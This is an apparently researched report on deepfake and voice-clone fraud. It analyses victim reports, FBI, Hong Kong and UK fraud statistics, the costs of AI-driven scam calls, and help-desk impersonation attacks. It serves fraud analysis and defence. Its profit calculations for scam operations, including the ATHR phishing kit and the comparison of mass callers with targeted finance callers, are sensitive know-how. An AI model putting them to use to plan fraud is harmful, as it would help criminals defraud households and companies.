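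Victims' impressions are weak evidence of whether a voice was cloned, since listeners in Barrington's study mistook about a third of genuine voices for AI. People who have read about voice cloning have more reason to make this mistake once they learn that they paid a criminal. Victims can also mistake a cloned voice for a human one. A grandmother who doesn't know that her grandson's voice can be copied may tell the police that the caller was a good actor or that the line was bad.

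### A deepfake as an excuse

Victims also have reasons to blame a deepfake. An employee who paid after seeing and hearing the finance chief looks less careless than one who paid after a single unconvincing email. Employers have similar reasons, because customers and shareholders may forgive a company for losing money to a sophisticated new attack sooner than for having no payment controls. Security vendors and journalists also have an interest in the more dramatic version.

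A corrupt insider could exploit the same sympathy by arranging a payment to an accomplice and then claiming to have acted on a call from the boss. If there is no recording, the claim is hard to disprove. An executive who really did order a bad payment could likewise insist that the voice on the phone was fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call a related problem the "liar's dividend": as the public learns about deepfakes, guilty people find it easier to dismiss genuine recordings as fabricated.

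This argument is a reason to investigate, but it would be unfair to treat it as evidence against a particular victim. In the Arup case, police publicly treated the employee as a fraud victim, and the company confirmed that the attackers had used fake voices and images. In Milan, Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) reports one suspect, whose foreign name may belong to an invented identity. According to il Giornale, the bank has taken no action against Molesini. Nothing public in either case points to an insider.

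Investigators can tell these explanations apart without determining whether the voice was synthetic. Phone records can show whether a call took place and how long it lasted. WhatsApp messages may survive on the target's phone, and tracing the money can lead to accounts connected to an employee. If the records show an hour of calls from unknown numbers and the money leads to strangers, the insider theory becomes much less likely.

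Blaming Arup's loss entirely on a perfect fake also distorts the lessons companies draw, because it implies that the remedy is better detection of fakes. A call to head office eventually exposed the fraud, and the same call would have exposed it a week earlier. That check would also have protected an employee who fell for a crude email, so a company can improve its controls without first working out how good the fake was.

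### Why these cases give no success rate

Attackers succeeded in four of the seven cases in the table (57%). This figure is meaningless as an estimate of how often deepfake fraud works, because an attack's outcome affects whether it becomes public. A bank that loses €95 million has to call the police, but an employee who ignores a strange voicemail may not mention it to anyone, and most companies have no reason to publicise a failed attempt.

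Suppose that a share *s* of attacks succeed, that a share *a* of the successes become public, and that a share *b* of the failures become public. The share of successes among the public cases is then

public success share = *sa* / [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*]

If 1,000 attacks have a true success rate of 2%, there are 20 successes and 980 failures. If half of the successes and 1% of the failures become public, the public sees about ten of each, and the attack seems to work half the time. A true success rate of 20% would give the same impression if 10% of the 200 successes and 2.5% of the 800 failures became public. Since nobody knows what share of successes or failures becomes public, even hundreds more newspaper reports would not reveal the true success rate.

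The public cases are also unusually large, so they can't be used to estimate the typical loss either. A loss of €95 million made headlines across Italy, but a shop that loses €3,000 to a fake supplier will probably appear only in a crime statistic, if at all. The public cases include only frauds that someone discovered, although victims will usually notice a fraudulent payment of any size when the supposed deal doesn't happen.

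Press reports on the New York case mention thousands of companies but disagree about what happened to them, so it is unclear whether that figure can serve as the missing denominator. Free Press Journal's *US Indicts 3 For Using AI Deepfakes To Impersonate CEOs & Lawyers*, an Indian news agency's report, describes thousands of companies as defrauded, which is implausible given the sums that prosecutors itemise.

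| Victim described by prosecutors | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, UK | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These six losses total about $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 18 more would account for the remaining $97 million, making 24 in all. With at least 2,000 victims, the rest would have lost an average of less than $50,000, which does not fit a scheme built around secret corporate deals, so the thousands were probably targets, most of whom paid nothing.

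On that reading, 24 victims among 2,000 to 10,000 targets would be a success rate of about 0.2% to 1.2%. The prosecutors may have itemised only the larger losses, in which case there were more victims and the rate was higher. Even so, the range suggests that the scheme could fail almost every time and still be very profitable. Takings of $129 million would average $13,000 to $65,000 per company targeted, including those that paid nothing.

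The figure is much weaker evidence about synthetic media. "Targeted" could mean that a company's name was on a list, that an employee received a message, or that someone spoke to a fake chief executive. If only 100 employees heard a cloned voice and 24 of them paid, the compliance rate after hearing the clone would be 24%, even though the rate per target was about 1% or less. The totals would also fit a gang that cloned voices for every target, or only for employees who hesitated.

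To estimate how much synthetic voices and faces changed the gang's success rate, investigators would need to know which targets received them and which received only messages or an ordinary call. The gang's call logs and chats might contain that information, particularly if it began using the technology partway through 2024–2026 or kept its old methods for some targets. The comparison would be flawed, because the gang probably put more effort into its most promising targets, but it would still be the first evidence from a real fraud to include both successes and failures.

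## What do fraud statistics show?

Police and bank statistics cover far more fraud than newspapers do, including losses too small to make the news. They can't be used to calculate a success rate, because few people who hang up on a fraudster report the call. But if synthetic media had made impersonation attacks much more successful in general, reported frauds and losses should have risen sharply, unless something else offset the increase. In the US, complaints about business email compromise (BEC) grew no faster in 2025 than complaints about online crime overall, and only about one in 180 BEC complaints mentioned AI.

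### What counts as "AI related"

The FBI collects these reports through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where victims can report any online crime. The centre's 2025 report was the first in its 25-year history to include a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints "AI related", with losses of about $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Fake investments account for $632 million of those losses. Some of these scams use fake videos of celebrities, but criminals also use AI to write thousands of different chats with victims, and the FBI does not separate the two. Four categories closer to the attacks in the earlier experiments and cases together account for only $76 million of the AI-related losses: business email compromise (BEC), government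 impersonation, tech-support fraud, and "confidence/romance" fraud, which includes fake family emergencies.

The label means that the complaint mentions AI. Nobody has to establish that the criminals used it. Victims may mention AI because they think a chatbot wrote the email that fooled them, or because they put money into a fake fund that claimed to trade with it. A finance clerk who never suspected that the voice on the phone was fake will not mention it.

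The counts are also imprecise. The FBI's breakdown by crime type leaves out about 8,900 of the AI complaints, with $95 million in losses, so it could be missing some BEC cases that mention AI. The FBI gives two different totals, 7,623 and 8,712, for AI complaints that involve cryptocurrency.

People aged 60 or over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.2% for all complainants. Criminals may use AI less on older people, but the figure would also be lower if older victims were less likely to know that software can copy a relative's voice.

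### Do victims lose more when AI is involved?

Dividing losses by complaints gives a rough answer for the four categories.

| Crime type | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | AI share of complaints | AI share of losses | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEC | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% | $123,000 | $224,000 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% | $25,000 | $27,000 |
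| Tech support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% | $45,000 | $34,000 |
| Confidence/romance | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% | $40,000 | $30,000 |

The gap varies by type of fraud. Business email compromise (BEC) complaints that mention AI have an average loss 82% above the BEC average. For tech-support and romance complaints that mention AI, the average loss is about 24% below the average for their type. For government impersonation, there is little difference.

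The BEC figure is consistent with the idea that scammers can ask for larger sums by convincingly impersonating a finance chief. But it is based on 135 complaints with total losses of $30.3 million, so a single loss of about $14 million could explain the whole gap, and Arup lost nearly twice that amount. The FBI does not publish individual losses, so outsiders cannot check whether one or two companies account for the difference.

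The cause could also run the other way, with larger losses making companies more likely to report AI. A company that loses several million dollars will probably hire investigators, who may find signs of AI and put them in the complaint, while a company that loses $20,000 may file a complaint without investigating.

The closest figure for family-emergency calls is the $5 million or more that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, in which someone imitates a loved one in trouble. The FBI includes it in the AI section but does not say whether it counts only complaints that mention AI. Either way, it is only about 0.5% of all confidence and romance losses. It is probably one of the least complete figures, since someone who has lost $1,200 to a fake grandson may be too embarrassed to report it.

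### How many fakes could the label miss?

Two unknowns determine how far the 135 BEC complaints understate the use of synthetic voices and video. Let *r* be the share of victims of such fakes who mention AI in their complaint, and let *f* be the share of the 135 that involved a fake voice or video and not just, for example, an AI-written email. Then

share of BEC complaints involving synthetic media = 0.545% × *f* / *r*

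| Victims of fakes who mention AI (*r*) | If all 135 involved a fake voice or video | If half did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 50 | 27% | 14% |

Nobody has measured *r*. Listeners in Barrington's identity test usually accepted a clone as the real speaker, which suggests that few victims notice anything during the call. However, BEC victims eventually learn that the boss never phoned, and by 2025 many of them had probably heard of voice cloning. One in ten therefore seems a more reasonable guess for *r* than one in 50. If half of all BEC complaints involved synthetic media, fewer than one in 90 of those victims would have mentioned AI.

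There is some evidence of an undercount. The $129 million in the New York indictment is more than four times the AI-linked BEC losses in the 2025 complaints, although the alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2026 and also hit companies outside the US.

Even a large share would not mean that cloning caused that many frauds, because some of the victims would have paid anyway. If synthetic media multiply an attack's success rate by *k*, and a share *q* of the successful attacks used them, the share that would not have succeeded without them is

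*q* × (1 − 1/*k*)

If complaints underreport AI use tenfold, *q* is 5.5%. If cloning doubles the success rate, about 2.7% of BEC complaints, or 675, would not have happened without it. If cloning multiplies the rate by five, the figure is 4.4%, or about 1,080 complaints. If the complaints that left out AI involved similar sums to those that mentioned it, synthetic media would be linked to a larger share of the losses, about $303 million or 10% of the BEC total.

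### Three years of BEC

The FBI did not label AI fraud separately in 2023 or 2024, so its statistics can't show whether AI fraud is growing. Its totals for business email compromise go back further.

| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

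Complaints of business email compromise (BEC) to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) were flat in 2024 and rose by 16% in 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives 859,532 IC3 complaints of all kinds for 2024, and that total rose by 17% in 2025. The average BEC loss fell in both years, by 10% in total before adjusting for inflation. One would expect it to have risen if criminals had widely used synthetic video or voices of executives to ask for more money.

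Suppose no attacks used cloning at first, then a share *c* of them did, and cloning multiplied their success rate by *k*. If nothing else changed, complaints would grow by a fraction *c* × (*k* − 1).

| Share of attacks that use a fake voice or face | Growth if success doubles | Growth if success rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 200% |

The 16% rise in complaints in 2025 is hard to reconcile with the bottom row. If every BEC attack had become twice as successful, attempts would have had to fall by about 42% to produce that rise. But a doubling of the success rate in one attack out of ten could easily be part of the 2025 increase. The trend is therefore decent evidence that a very effective technique has not spread through most of BEC, but almost no evidence about how well a less widespread technique works for the criminals who use it.

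Complaints of government impersonation rose by 87% in 2025, from 17,367 to 32,424, and losses nearly doubled. More calls and messages are a simpler explanation than AI making the scams more successful. Fewer than 1% of the complaints mentioned AI, and hardly anyone knows the voice of the official who is supposedly phoning, so cloning it would help little.

### Why the trend can't settle it

The calculation assumes that nothing else changed, and several things did.

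Defences are the biggest problem in interpreting fraud statistics, because stricter checks can cancel out a rise in the share of targets who comply. If fraud stays flat, cloning may have no effect, or it may have a large effect that employers have spent heavily to offset.

Reporting also changes from year to year. Some of the 17% rise in all complaints may come from people becoming more willing to report, and the FBI warns that one person may file more than one complaint. News about deepfakes might prompt victims to report fraud they would once have kept to themselves.

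The number of attempts is also unknown. Investment fraud losses rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, so some gangs may have switched from BEC to investment fraud. If they did, BEC complaints could have held steady while the number of attacks fell and a larger share succeeded. Ruling this out would require a count of all attempts, including those that employees ignored, but IC3 receives reports mainly from people who have a reason to complain.

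### Hong Kong's count of deepfake frauds

Hong Kong's police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, lists three cases up to the end of May 2024. One was the Arup fraud. In another, a gang used face-swapping software and stolen identities to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. In the third, an employee of a trading company spent nearly half an hour in a video conference with a fake finance chief, who told them to transfer almost HK$4 million. The police had also found 21 deepfake clips of officials or celebrities online, but nobody had reported losing money directly because of them.

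Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake-related scams among 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026, according to the Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). They recorded 38 email scams, the nearest category to business email compromise, in those five months, compared with 128 in 2025. There were 197 in 2024, according to the Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2025).

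The true figure is probably above zero. Hong Kong's largest single fraud in the first nine months of 2025 was a deepfake case worth HK$145 million, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. Bangkok Post's *Hong Kongers lose B870m to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used* reported that the victim, a merchant buying cryptocurrency-mining equipment, made three transfers after receiving WhatsApp voice messages that seemed to come from the supplier's finance manager. Criminals who had taken that much are unlikely to have all stopped a few months later.

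In August 2026 The Standard described a businessman who had lost more than HK$10 million to a deepfake voice message imitating his father. The case may fall outside the January to May period of the official count, so it doesn't prove the count wrong. But police mentioned it in a briefing about hijacked WhatsApp accounts, and they could easily record a fraud like this as account theft. Similarly, in July 2026 the government told legislators that police do not count blackmail cases involving AI, because AI is a tool and not a category of crime (Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*).

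The same briefing included the case of a financial manager who sent HK$12.2 million after getting instructions from his supervisor's hijacked account. Police did not mention a fake voice in that case, but the loss was about as large as the businessman's.

Cloning a relative's voice should help most in telephone scams. In Hong Kong, reports of these scams nearly tripled from 3,213 in 2023 to 9,204 in 2024, then fell to 4,922 in the first eight months of 2025, a monthly rate about a fifth lower (Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* of October 2025). One of the main types is the "guess who" call, in which a stranger gets the target to name a friend or relative and then pretends to be that person. People aged 60 or over made up 58% of the victims of "guess who" calls in 2025. Better cloned voices could in principle explain the rise in 2024, but voices did not get worse in 2025, so changes in call volume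 or defences must explain at least the fall. By the end of August 2025, the authorities had cancelled the registrations of about 3.67 million prepaid SIM cards that broke the rules, which would make mass calling harder.

Total losses in Hong Kong depend heavily on a few cases. Lo (2024) reported in the South China Morning Post that online scams rose by less than 1% in the first five months of 2024, while losses rose by 37%, or about HK$590 million. Arup's HK$200 million loss accounted for about a third of that rise. Without that case, losses would have risen much less, even with the same techniques and success rate. In 2025, deception cases of all kinds fell by 2.9% and losses by 11.3%, according to Hong Kong Police's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*.

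### UK bank losses

British figures are clearer evidence against a large net effect. UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, reports that losses from CEO fraud, invoice and mandate scams, and impersonation scams all fell to record lows in 2025. These frauds depend most on posing as someone the victim trusts, and losses from them fell while voice cloning was getting cheaper and better.

Total UK losses from payment fraud rose by 4% to £1.28 billion, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). Unauthorised fraud fell by 5%, but losses from authorised push payments, where the criminal tricks the victim into sending the money, rose by 19% to £576.4 million. Investment scams account for roughly two-thirds of that rise and reached a record £221.5 million. US losses also grew most in investment fraud, so criminals in both countries may have found it more profitable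 than impersonating executives.

UK Finance credits the record lows to the industry's investment in fraud prevention. This explanation is plausible, though one would expect it from a trade body for banks. If it is right, the British figures reflect banks' checks more than the persuasiveness of cloned voices. The figures are consistent with clones persuading more people while banks stop more of the payments. The statistics also measure money and accounts, not people who were called. UK Finance (2026) defines a "case" as a defrauded card or account, so a victim with two accounts can count twice and a target who refused to pay doesn't count.

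### Why counts of "deepfake attempts" don't measure success

The largest numbers in this field are percentage rises in deepfake attempts, which often come from companies that sell detection or identity checks. In a 2024 question, the Hong Kong legislator Tan Yueheng cited an unnamed study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in the first quarter of that year. Police had recorded one case in that quarter and none in the first quarter of 2023.

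Both could be right if they counted different things. Police count frauds that they uncovered or that someone reported. A company selling identity checks can count only what its software flags, such as a fake face submitted to open an account. Those attempts failed, at least at that check. The count leaves out the fakes that fooled the software, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

The number flagged also rises when the company gains customers or improves its software. In this invented example, both happen at once.

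| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks carried out | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Deepfakes among them | 100 | 250 |
| Share of deepfakes the software catches | 20% | 80% |
| Deepfakes flagged | 20 | 200 |
| Deepfakes that got through | 80 | 50 |

The company could truthfully announce a tenfold rise in detected deepfakes even as the share of checks involving a deepfake fell from 0.1% to 0.06% and fewer fakes got through than the year before. A small starting number also makes the percentage increase look more dramatic.

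Even an accurate count of attempts would supply only the first term in the formula for total takings. It would not show whether a fake works better than the method it replaced, since fraudsters who once submitted a stolen photo might now submit a face swap and fail just as often. Identity-check companies could help answer this because they see both failures and successes. They would need to publish how many accounts later turned out to be fraudulent, and how often applicants got through with synthetic faces compared with stolen photos or forged documents.

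## Do cheaper attacks matter more than more convincing ones?

Fraud statistics don't show whether a scam is working more often or criminals are attempting it more often. Heiding and colleagues conclude from their 4,100-person experiment that the main danger of AI phone scams today is the economics of automation rather than superhuman persuasion, though they don't rule out the latter in future systems. A human caller holds one conversation at a time and usually expects to be paid, while software can hold hundreds at once.

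Lower cost matters more than a more convincing impersonation in some attacks but not in others. When criminals phone strangers for small sums, the cost of calling determines whether the scam is profitable. When they phone finance staff about large transfers, labour is a minor expense, so a slightly more convincing call is worth more than a much cheaper one.

### What an hour of calling earns

Heiding and colleagues estimated the expected profit from an hour of scam calls. A human caller on US wages loses about $27 an hour. The Llama, OpenAI and Play.AI voices also lose money, but Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs earn between $1 and $3 an hour. Building the system costs $16,120, based on about 260 hours of a machine-learning engineer's time at $62 an hour. The hourly profit is that sum divided by the time each voice needs to recover it.

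| Voice | Days of calling to recover $16,120 | Hours, at 24 a day | Implied profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 226 | 5,424 | $2.97 |
| Gemini | 282 | 6,768 | $2.38 |
| Sesame | 655 | 15,720 | $1.03 |

The figures match the $1–3 range only if the software calls around the clock. A gang that phoned people for 12 hours a day would need 452 days to recover the development cost with the ElevenLabs voice. But this assumes a single line, and the same program can run many calls at once. With 20 lines running around the clock, the gang would recover the cost in about 11 days. The development cost could deter a lone criminal but hardly matters to a large gang.

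The hourly profit matters more, and it is small enough that changing one assumption could reverse the result. The most doubtful assumption is that human callers earn US wages, since scam call centres often operate from poorer countries. In their earlier email study, Heiding and colleagues calculated profits at both US and foreign wages, and every kind of attack was about $29 an hour more profitable at the foreign wage. If the same gap applied to phone calls, the human caller's $27 loss would become a profit of about $2, roughly level with the AI voices. In an online comment, Heiding wrote that a Philippine worker paid about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, although he expects that to change in the coming years.

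The email study's results also depend heavily on how much money each success brings in, which researchers can't easily observe. Changing one assumption from low to high turned an hourly loss of $11 into a profit of $310 for AI-written email at US wages. AI's advantage was clearer in email than it is on the phone. For a group of about 5,000 targets, AI phishing was more profitable than a human expert at every setting, even when the expert earned foreign wages. An email takes a few cents' worth of text, while a phone call needs minutes of synthetic speech.

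Answer rates are harder to account for, because they may fall as calls get cheaper. *When Consumers Stop Answering, Everyone Loses*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, cites a survey in which 68% of US adults reported getting scam calls at least weekly. It describes ignoring unknown numbers as learned behaviour. If every gang used cheap software to call ten times as many people, some of the extra calls would only teach more people not to answer.

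### What a successful call costs

Two studies from 2024 put the cost of a successful AI call at around a dollar or less. Figueiredo and colleagues paid an average of 38.5 cents per scam call by their bot, ViKing. Dividing by the compliance rate gives a cost per success of $0.50 among people given no warning (77% complied) and about $1.16 among those given the strongest warning (33%). Voice synthesis made up 72% of the cost of a call.

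These figures depend on people complying as readily as paid volunteers guarding invented secrets. If only one real conversation in 1,000 succeeded, the same calls would cost $385 per success, and a scam that took $500 from each victim would leave only $115 after the cost of the calls. ViKing also made calls only in English.

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether an AI could talk to a victim and operate the necessary websites at the same time. They ran five scams five times each. A researcher played a gullible victim, so the 36% success rate measures how often the software worked, not how persuasive it was. Many of the failures came from misheard usernames and passwords.

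The average cost of under $0.75 per successful scam leaves out failed attempts. A successful bank transfer scam cost $2.51, but only one attempt in five worked. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each successful bank transfer scam cost $12.55, and the average across the five scams was about $2.90. Both figures are still tiny compared with what a bank transfer scam could steal.

The 2024 prices were low per call but high per hour. ViKing's scam calls lasted 109 seconds on average, so an hour of continuous talk cost about $12.70, or 21 cents a minute. A worker on $2 an hour would cost less than a sixth as much. The bot costs money only while it is talking, but mass dialling reduces that advantage. *Как ИИ масштабирует телефонное мошенничество в России* (ComNews, 2026), a Russian opinion piece on AI and phone fraud, points out that ordinary telephone equipment could dial a thousand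 numbers at once long before neural networks. Mass dialling filters out everyone who doesn't answer or hangs up immediately, so human scammers can spend most of their time on people who are already listening. At ViKing's prices, a $2 worker would be cheaper as long as he spent more than about 16% of his shift talking.

Cheaper voice models would change this quickly. If speech synthesis cost 90% less than ViKing paid and nothing else changed, an hour of talk would cost about $4.50, still more than double the $2 wage. To match that wage, the whole system would have to cost about three cents a minute, a sixth of its 2024 cost. The effect on Heiding's estimate would be larger. If an hour with the ElevenLabs voice included the $9 of synthesis that ViKing paid for, the same 90% cut would raise profit from $3 to about $11 an hour, and one line would recover the development cost in 60 days instead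 of 226.

Criminals can also avoid the development cost by buying a finished product. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes a kit called ATHR, on sale for $4,000 plus 10% of profits. An operator who earned Heiding's $3 an hour would keep about $2.70 and recover the $4,000 in roughly 62 days of continuous calling on one line. ATHR also avoids the answer-rate problem, because it emails fake security alerts and waits for the target to ring the number in them. An AI agent or a human operator then takes the call and tries to get a verification code. The kit still has a workspace for human operators, which suggests that its sellers don't expect every buyer to rely on AI alone.

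### When a small gain in persuasion is worth more

An attacker's takings are attempts × success rate × loss per success, and profit is takings minus costs. The table compares two hypothetical attackers. The mass caller phones 20,000 strangers. The finance caller researches 20 employees who can approve payments and takes $123,000 from each victim, the FBI's average loss per business email compromise complaint.

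| | Mass caller | Finance caller |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20,000 | 20 |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Loss per success | $500 | $123,000 |
| Takings | $10,000 | $123,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.45 | $500 |
| Profit | $1,000 | $113,000 |
| Profit if costs fall by 90% | $9,100 | $122,000 |
| Profit if the success rate rises by a fifth | $3,000 | $137,600 |

Cutting costs by 90% multiplies the mass caller's profit by nine but adds only 8% to the finance caller's. Raising the finance caller's success rate from 5% to 6% adds 22%. In general, a proportional rise *g* in the success rate is worth more than a proportional fall *f* in costs when

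*g* > *f* × (costs / takings)

The mass caller spends 90% of takings on calls, so the success rate would have to rise by 81% to add as much profit as a 90% cut in the cost of calls. The finance caller spends 8% of takings on calls, so a 7% rise in the success rate, from 5% to about 5.4%, would be enough.

The New York indictment fits the second pattern. The gang allegedly took an estimated $13,000 or more per company targeted, so even $500 of labour on each company would have used less than 4% of the takings. It had far more to gain from making its impersonation of chief executives more convincing than from making it cheaper.

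The table understates how much the mass caller gains from lower costs, because the savings can fund more calls. The original budget of $9,000 would buy 200,000 calls at the lower price. If the success rate held, the mass caller would have 200 victims instead of 20 and a profit of $91,000. The finance caller can't expand as easily, because researching each target takes time and few employees can send $123,000. Cheaper research by AI eases the first limit, but the quality is lower. In the Braunschweig email experiment, the human expert spent seven minutes on each target and got more than twice the model's click rate. That extra time is worthwhile when $123,000 is at stake.

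Lower costs probably do more to increase the number of victims, while better impersonation does more to increase the money lost to each large fraud. Cheaper attacks are the more likely threat to households, and more convincing ones to finance departments.

### Have criminals replaced their callers?

Counts of unwanted calls are huge but provide little evidence about AI. The call-blocking company Nomorobo (2026) monitors 300,000 disused phone lines, which received 75.9 million calls in 2025, or about five per line each week. In Russia, the mobile operator MTS counted 3.17 billion blocked calls that year, according to ComNews. Both totals include ordinary sales calls.

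Hiya, which monitors more than 100,000 numbers of its own, reports AI-generated audio in one in four of the calls it reviewed in early 2025. This figure is more relevant, but an AI voice reading a recorded message replaces an older recording rather than a paid caller. A count of calls in which software held a conversation would be more useful, but none of these companies provides one.

The best evidence on whether AI is replacing scam workers comes from scam compounds, guarded sites in Southeast Asia where gangs force trafficked people to defraud strangers online. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, mostly low-level workers, about romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a relationship by text over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. All 34 people they asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said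 that workers used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. But nobody described AI running the trust-building stage or the whole scam alone. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models. This fits the arithmetic for a $2 worker, since replacing workers who are barely paid would save even less.

Later reports describe much the same arrangement. Fortune (2025) quotes Ling Li, one of Gressel's co-authors, as saying that AI already writes and sends the first messages in some centres and may eventually take over later steps. At a security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated a reply generator with built-in voice cloning. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), he stressed that such tools help workers carry out scams but don't automate them.

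Gangs are also still recruiting. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, reports that at least 300,000 people are in the compounds. According to PBS, the head of the UN migration agency said it was seeing many more trafficking cases, with gangs looking for people who speak English very well. Gangs that had replaced their callers with AI would have little use for fluent English speakers. AI may still have replaced some callers, though, because a growing industry can automate some jobs and still need more people.

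AI lets those workers use more languages. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, examined the source code of a translation tool that scammers use and found it covered more than 100 languages. The workers Gressel interviewed used ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and other languages. Nearly all of this evidence concerns typed messages, but Hiya lists software that removes a foreign accent among scammers' uses of AI. Such software would let a gang sound local while keeping its low-paid callers, so the gain is more in persuasion than in labour costs.

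Attacks can also become cheaper and more convincing at the same time. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat by text for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers agreed when the AI asked, and four when the human did. The sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours' training in scammers' methods. But the volunteers sent the AI at least 70% of their messages, and some praised it as a good listener. A worker in a scam compound who is handling dozens of chats would struggle to give each victim that much attention, but software can do it at very little extra cost.

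Scam compounds don't use the cheapest labour for everything. In one division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff followed scripts to find victims and build trust. Once a victim was ready to invest, these workers had to hand the conversation to senior staff, because a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. Insiders considered this stage too important to leave to software. Compounds also routinely used face-swapping in brief video calls to convince doubtful victims that the person in the photos was real.

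## Which account-recovery methods hold when a voice or face can be faked?

Some impersonators want access to an account instead of a payment. Their easiest way in is often account recovery, which restores access for people who have lost a password or device. Because these people can't log in, the organisation has to identify them some other way. A cloned voice or swapped face helps an impersonator only if that check depends on how the person sounds or looks.

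### How a reset undoes a strong login

Many employers require two proofs of identity at login, usually a password and a code or prompt on the employee's phone. An employee who loses the phone calls the help desk. The agent asks some questions, sets a temporary password, removes the lost phone from the account and lets the caller register a new one. The login system then accepts whoever holds the new phone, even if a criminal talked the agent into allowing it.

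A stronger login therefore helps only up to a point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt to trick an employee out of their login succeeds 5% of the time, and so does a call to the help desk. If the two attempts are independent, an attacker who tries both has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.05) = 9.75%

If the company then adopts a login that nobody can be tricked out of, the attacker's chance of success falls to 5%. A second call to the help desk would bring it back to 9.75%, and 14 calls would raise it above 50%. Agents can prevent this only if they know about the calls their colleagues refused.

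### Break-ins with an ordinary voice

The bleach maker Clorox is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (Today's General Counsel) reports Clorox's central claim that a criminal got past the identity checks twice in one day in August 2023 by phoning and posing as an employee. Clorox says in its complaint that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy".

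Clorox says Cognizant's agents were supposed to send callers to Clorox's own verification and reset tool, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). In a transcript quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the caller says he has no password and the agent offers to provide one. Clorox chose these partial transcripts, and Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of services and that it performed them reasonably.

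The intruder then changed the phone numbers that received login codes, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Clorox had to pause manufacturing and claims $380 million in damages. SecurityWeek notes that nobody has confirmed the suspected link to Scattered Spider.

Two other well-known attacks seem to have started in a similar way. In September 2023 criminals broke into the casino company MGM Resorts, reportedly after a short call to its help desk from someone posing as an employee. MGM put the cost at about $100 million. In 2025 an attack led the British retailer Marks & Spencer to stop taking online orders for more than six weeks. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had got in through an impersonation involving a third party. No voice clone has been reported in either case, but this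 is weak evidence that none was used, because neither company has released a recording and the account of the MGM call comes largely from people who claimed to speak for the attackers.

The evidence is much better for the attack on Odido, a Dutch phone company that lost the personal data of more than six million customers in February 2026, because the police have a recording. The caller posed as an IT worker and, according to Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026), used so much internal jargon that the employee took him for a colleague. The employee entered a username and password on a fake login page and then passed on a verification code.

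The police broadcast the caller's voice in September, hoping someone would recognise it. Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, describes it as the hacker's real voice and quotes the security researcher Troy Hunt: "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page."

According to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026), the company had become suspicious after a call the day before and had warned its staff, but the second call still worked.

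In the Odido attack, the caller phoned an employee and pretended to be IT staff. At Clorox, the caller phoned the IT help desk and pretended to be an employee. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) describes both methods in a single series of attacks since mid-2025. In several of those attacks, support staff reset login protections or registered a device for the attacker. If Clorox's account is right, a cloned voice could not have helped the caller, because the help-desk agents handed over passwords without one.

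### Break-ins with a reported clone

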